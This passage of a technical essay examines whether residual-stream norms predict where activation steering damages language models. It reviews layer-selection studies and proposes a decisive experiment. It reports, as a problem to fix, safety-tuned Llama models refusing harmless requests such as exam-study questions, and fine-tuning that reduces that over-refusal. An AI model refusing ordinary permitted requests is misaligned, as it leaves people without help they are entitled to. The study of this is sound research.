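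The closest existing experiment is another part of *How Far Can You Steer?*, which measured how steering towards one behaviour affects the other six. It used a relative dose of 0.20 at seven relative depths from 0.25 to 0.75. The average change in the probability of the other behaviours peaked at 0.036, at a relative depth of 0.42, and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The norm usually keeps rising through this part of a model, so we would not expect a peak there if side effects steadily increased or decreased with the norm.

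This is only indirect evidence about damage, because a change in another behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability. The study also built a separate vector for each behaviour at each layer, so the peak may be where the vectors are most effective rather than where the model is most fragile. In the three models with 32 layers, the layer at relative depth 0.42 was also chosen for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour, so the strongest side effects appeared where steering worked best.

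Random vectors would avoid the problem of vector quality. The study tested 20 random directions at each of 109 settings, all with the same norm as the behaviour vector. The behaviour vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones hardly changed it. This shows that the effect on behaviour depends on direction as well as size, but it doesn't show how much damage the random vectors did. Adding random vectors at every layer and scoring the model on MMLU or GSM8K would supply much of the missing evidence.

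Billa's measurements in Gemma-2-2B are also evidence against treating a large norm as a sign of tolerance. Layer 24 had a larger norm than layer 22, but it appeared more sensitive after a rough correction for that difference.

The number of remaining layers that can dilute, correct or amplify a change may explain such differences better than the norm does. The norm usually rises with depth, so even if damage varied with the norm across the layers of one model, the number of remaining layers could be the cause.

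### A layer window justified by norm growth

Liu and colleagues, who projected Llama activations onto a few main directions, make the most direct use of norms to choose layers. They wanted to stop models trained to refuse dangerous requests from also refusing harmless ones. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined to answer "How can I smash my exam next week?"

Their intervention changes fine-tuning rather than activations at run time. They collect residual streams from a window of neighbouring layers and add a term to the training loss:

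$$-\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ measures how much the activations vary along their $j$-th main direction. Minimising this term pushes most of the variation into $k$ directions. Elsewhere the paper describes the term as penalising concentrated variation, but the formula does the opposite. In the paper's tests, the method raised a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B's score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.51 to 0.86, while its MMLU score stayed at 0.42. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the XSTest score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 and the MMLU score fell from 0.66 to 0.65.

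They justify the choice of layers by pointing to exponential growth in the norm, which they call "a principled guide" to the window. They argue that this growth amplifies early changes, so intervening at earlier layers can reshape the whole residual stream. This argument has several problems.

Their formula doesn't match their explanation. They attribute the growth to updates that point roughly along the stream, but their growth factor, $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the relative update, is correct only for updates perpendicular to the stream. For aligned updates, the factor would be $1 + r$.

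Their measurements are also hard to interpret. They report that the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers, as Dalili and colleagues list. The numbers 0 to 31 may refer to 32 recording points, two per layer (after attention and after the MLP), or the values may come from a different model. The norm would grow by about 16% per step over 31 steps, or about 36% over 15. The plot cited as evidence doesn't resolve this, because its caption describes the average distance of harmful prompts from their common centre. Adding the same long vector to every prompt's activation would increase the norms without changing that distance.

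Even accurate measurements wouldn't identify a safe window of layers. If the norm grows by the same percentage at every layer, no layer stands out. Norm growth alone also dilutes an early change rather than amplifying it, as it does with steering vectors. And if early changes did have the most influence, the earliest window should have worked best.

The norm profile did not locate the safe layers for Liu and colleagues. They compared three windows, at relative depths of 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7, and chose the middle one, which they report gave the best balance of safety and stable activations. That result went against the argument from norms, but it is thin evidence for the middle window because they give no separate scores for the three windows and tested nothing beyond 0.7.

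Norm growth could also give later layers more weight if the activations from a window go into the calculation without rescaling. With growth of 36% per layer, the last of four layers would contribute about half of the total variation, assuming that the spread between prompts grows in proportion to the norm. The training term would then act mainly on the end of the window.

### Choosing layers by other signals

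Other methods for choosing a steering layer use the activations of contrasting examples instead of the norm of the stream. One such signal is class separation, which measures how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. If $B$ measures the variation between the two classes and $W$ the variation within them, the separation score is

$$D = \frac{B}{B+W}.$$

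An earlier method called LayerNavigator adds a second score for how consistently the individual examples point along the steering vector.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) propose a different signal in *TOPOSTEER*. For each pair of examples, they subtract the negative activation from the positive one, which gives a cloud of displacement vectors. A layer's score is the total length of the shortest set of straight lines that connects every point in the cloud. The score is high when the displacements differ a lot from one another.

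The total length of the lines can rank layers in the opposite order from class separation. Suppose $B$ and $W$ are equal at one layer, and another layer has the same class averages but examples spread twice as widely around them. The separation score falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because $W$ is four times as large, while the total length of the lines doubles.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules on six personality traits and five Llama and Qwen models. They used about 700 pairs of examples to choose the layers and 100 new questions to test them. The table gives the probability of the answer that matches the trait, averaged over traits and models.

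| Rule for choosing layers | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Class separation alone | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| Random | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| TOPOSTEER | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| TOPOSTEER, displacements scaled to length 1 | 79.2% | 82.2% |

Class separation alone did no better than a random choice. TOPOSTEER's advantage over LayerNavigator is also less secure than it looks from the averages. Across the 15 combinations of model and number of layers (one, two or three), its basic version won seven, lost seven and tied one. The version that scales displacements to length 1 won 10, lost four and tied one, but almost all of its lead with one layer came from the smallest Qwen model.

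Both versions remove most of the information about activation magnitude. They first standardise every coordinate so that layers with large values don't get high scores for that reason alone. The more successful version also removes the length of each displacement. It still found effective layers without the lengths, though this doesn't prove that lengths are useless.

Nguyen and colleagues steered every chosen layer with its raw difference-of-means vector and a coefficient of 1, so the relative dose varied between layers. This makes their most striking example hard to interpret. For conscientiousness in the smallest Qwen model, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the length-1 version chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the model, and reached 84.9%. The late layers may have scored higher because their vectors were stronger relative to the stream. The questions also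 had yes-or-no answers, and tests with one-word answers can favour late layers, so steering there might not work as well for longer answers. MMLU scores changed little on average, but the layer-deletion experiments showed that MMLU misses some kinds of damage.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use agreement between examples to narrow the search for a layer in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* They wrote definitions of 20 concepts, such as sycophancy and an obsession with cooking. For each concept, they had GPT-5 generate five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions, then combined every pair with every question. This gave 500 difference vectors per layer for each concept, recorded at the last token of the prompt. A layer's alignment score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so the vectors' lengths don't affect the score.

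They then ran an automated search over layers and coefficients, using up to 50 trials. A language model scored the steered answers on coherence and how strongly they expressed the concept. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and hardly changed the best score. But it noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. Alignment is therefore useful for shortening a search but can't replace it. The score includes coherence but no tests of knowledge or reasoning, so a high-scoring layer isn't necessarily safe by the definition used here.

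The best layer also varied with the concept. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, it was between layers 24 and 45 for 19 of the 20 concepts, but layer 5 for a professional tone. Some of this variation may be chance, because several layers often worked almost equally well. Even so, a model has one norm profile for a given kind of text, so the profile can't explain why one concept works best at layer 24 and another at layer 45. At most, it could predict damage common to all the concepts.

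Robertson and colleagues did find magnitudes useful for building the vectors. In Gemma-3-27B, scaling each difference vector to length 1 before averaging improved 12 of the 20 concepts. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest and had dominated the average. In the other two models, the spread of lengths was smaller and didn't predict whether scaling would help.

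Steering the model at candidate layers and measuring the result may be quick enough to make such shortcuts less important. Nguyen and colleagues compared TOPOSTEER with W2S-Multi, which tests layers on labelled prompts and learns to choose them for each new input. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and TOPOSTEER 78.9%. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes to run all six traits, compared with 8.4 for TOPOSTEER, and had slightly higher perplexity (14.5 versus 13.8).

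Neither study's main comparison includes a rule that chooses layers by the norm of the residual stream. Such a rule would first have to do better than choosing layers at random, and choosing them by class separation did not.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would steer at every layer with equal relative doses and check whether the norm helps to predict the damage. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the norm from that of depth. If the norm grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line with the layer number, and the two effects can't be separated using that model alone. Linear growth helps only a little, because over 32 layers the logarithm of the norm and the layer number would still have a correlation of 0.92.

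The experiment therefore needs models with different norm profiles. It could include plain pre-norm models such as Llama, models such as Gemma 2 that normalise sublayer outputs, and the EleutherAI models whose norms decrease in the last layers. Pairs of models trained on the same data with different normalisation, like those of Kim and colleagues, would be especially useful.

For each model, the procedure would be:

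1. Measure the median norm at every layer on the kind of text that the model will process during the test, leaving out tokens with massive activations.
2. At each layer, add vectors at relative doses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, again skipping those tokens. Use 20 random directions and five behaviour vectors, all scaled to the same norm, because random directions alone could underestimate the damage.
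3. Measure the KL divergence between the steered and original predictions on unrelated text. For a smaller set of directions, also measure accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.
4. For the behaviour vectors, measure the gain in the target behaviour, both on multiple-choice questions and in free-form answers.

With 32 layers, this makes 3,200 combinations of layer, dose and direction. If each used about 33,000 tokens, as the Wikipedia test in *How Far Can You Steer?* did, the KL measurements would need about 105 million tokens per model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would probably take a few hours on one data-centre GPU, and the benchmarks would take longer.

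The analysis could then fit

$$\log K = c_m + c_1 \log \eta + c_2 \log n_l + c_3 x_l + c_4 x_l^2,$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $n_l$ the median norm at layer $l$ and $x_l$ the relative depth. The constant $c_m$ differs between models and absorbs the arbitrary overall level of their norms. The squared term allows damage to peak in the middle of a model. A second version could add each layer's relative update, which may be a better predictor than the norm.

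The most important coefficient is $c_2$. If it is close to zero, the norm matters only because it sets the dose. If it is clearly negative, layers with larger norms tolerate equal doses better than their depth alone would suggest. A stricter test would be to fit the formula to all but one family of models and predict the damage in the family left out, once with the norm term and once without. The norm profile would be a useful guide to damage only if the norm term made those predictions more accurate. Tests with the behaviour vectors would then show whether the layers it identifies as safer also allow enough of the target effect.

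The researchers can use the rescaling argument to check the experiment. If they flatten one model's norm profile with the scale factors described earlier and repeat the measurements, the damage at each layer and dose should stay the same except for rounding error. If it changes by more than that, the software is measuring the norm or applying the dose incorrectly.
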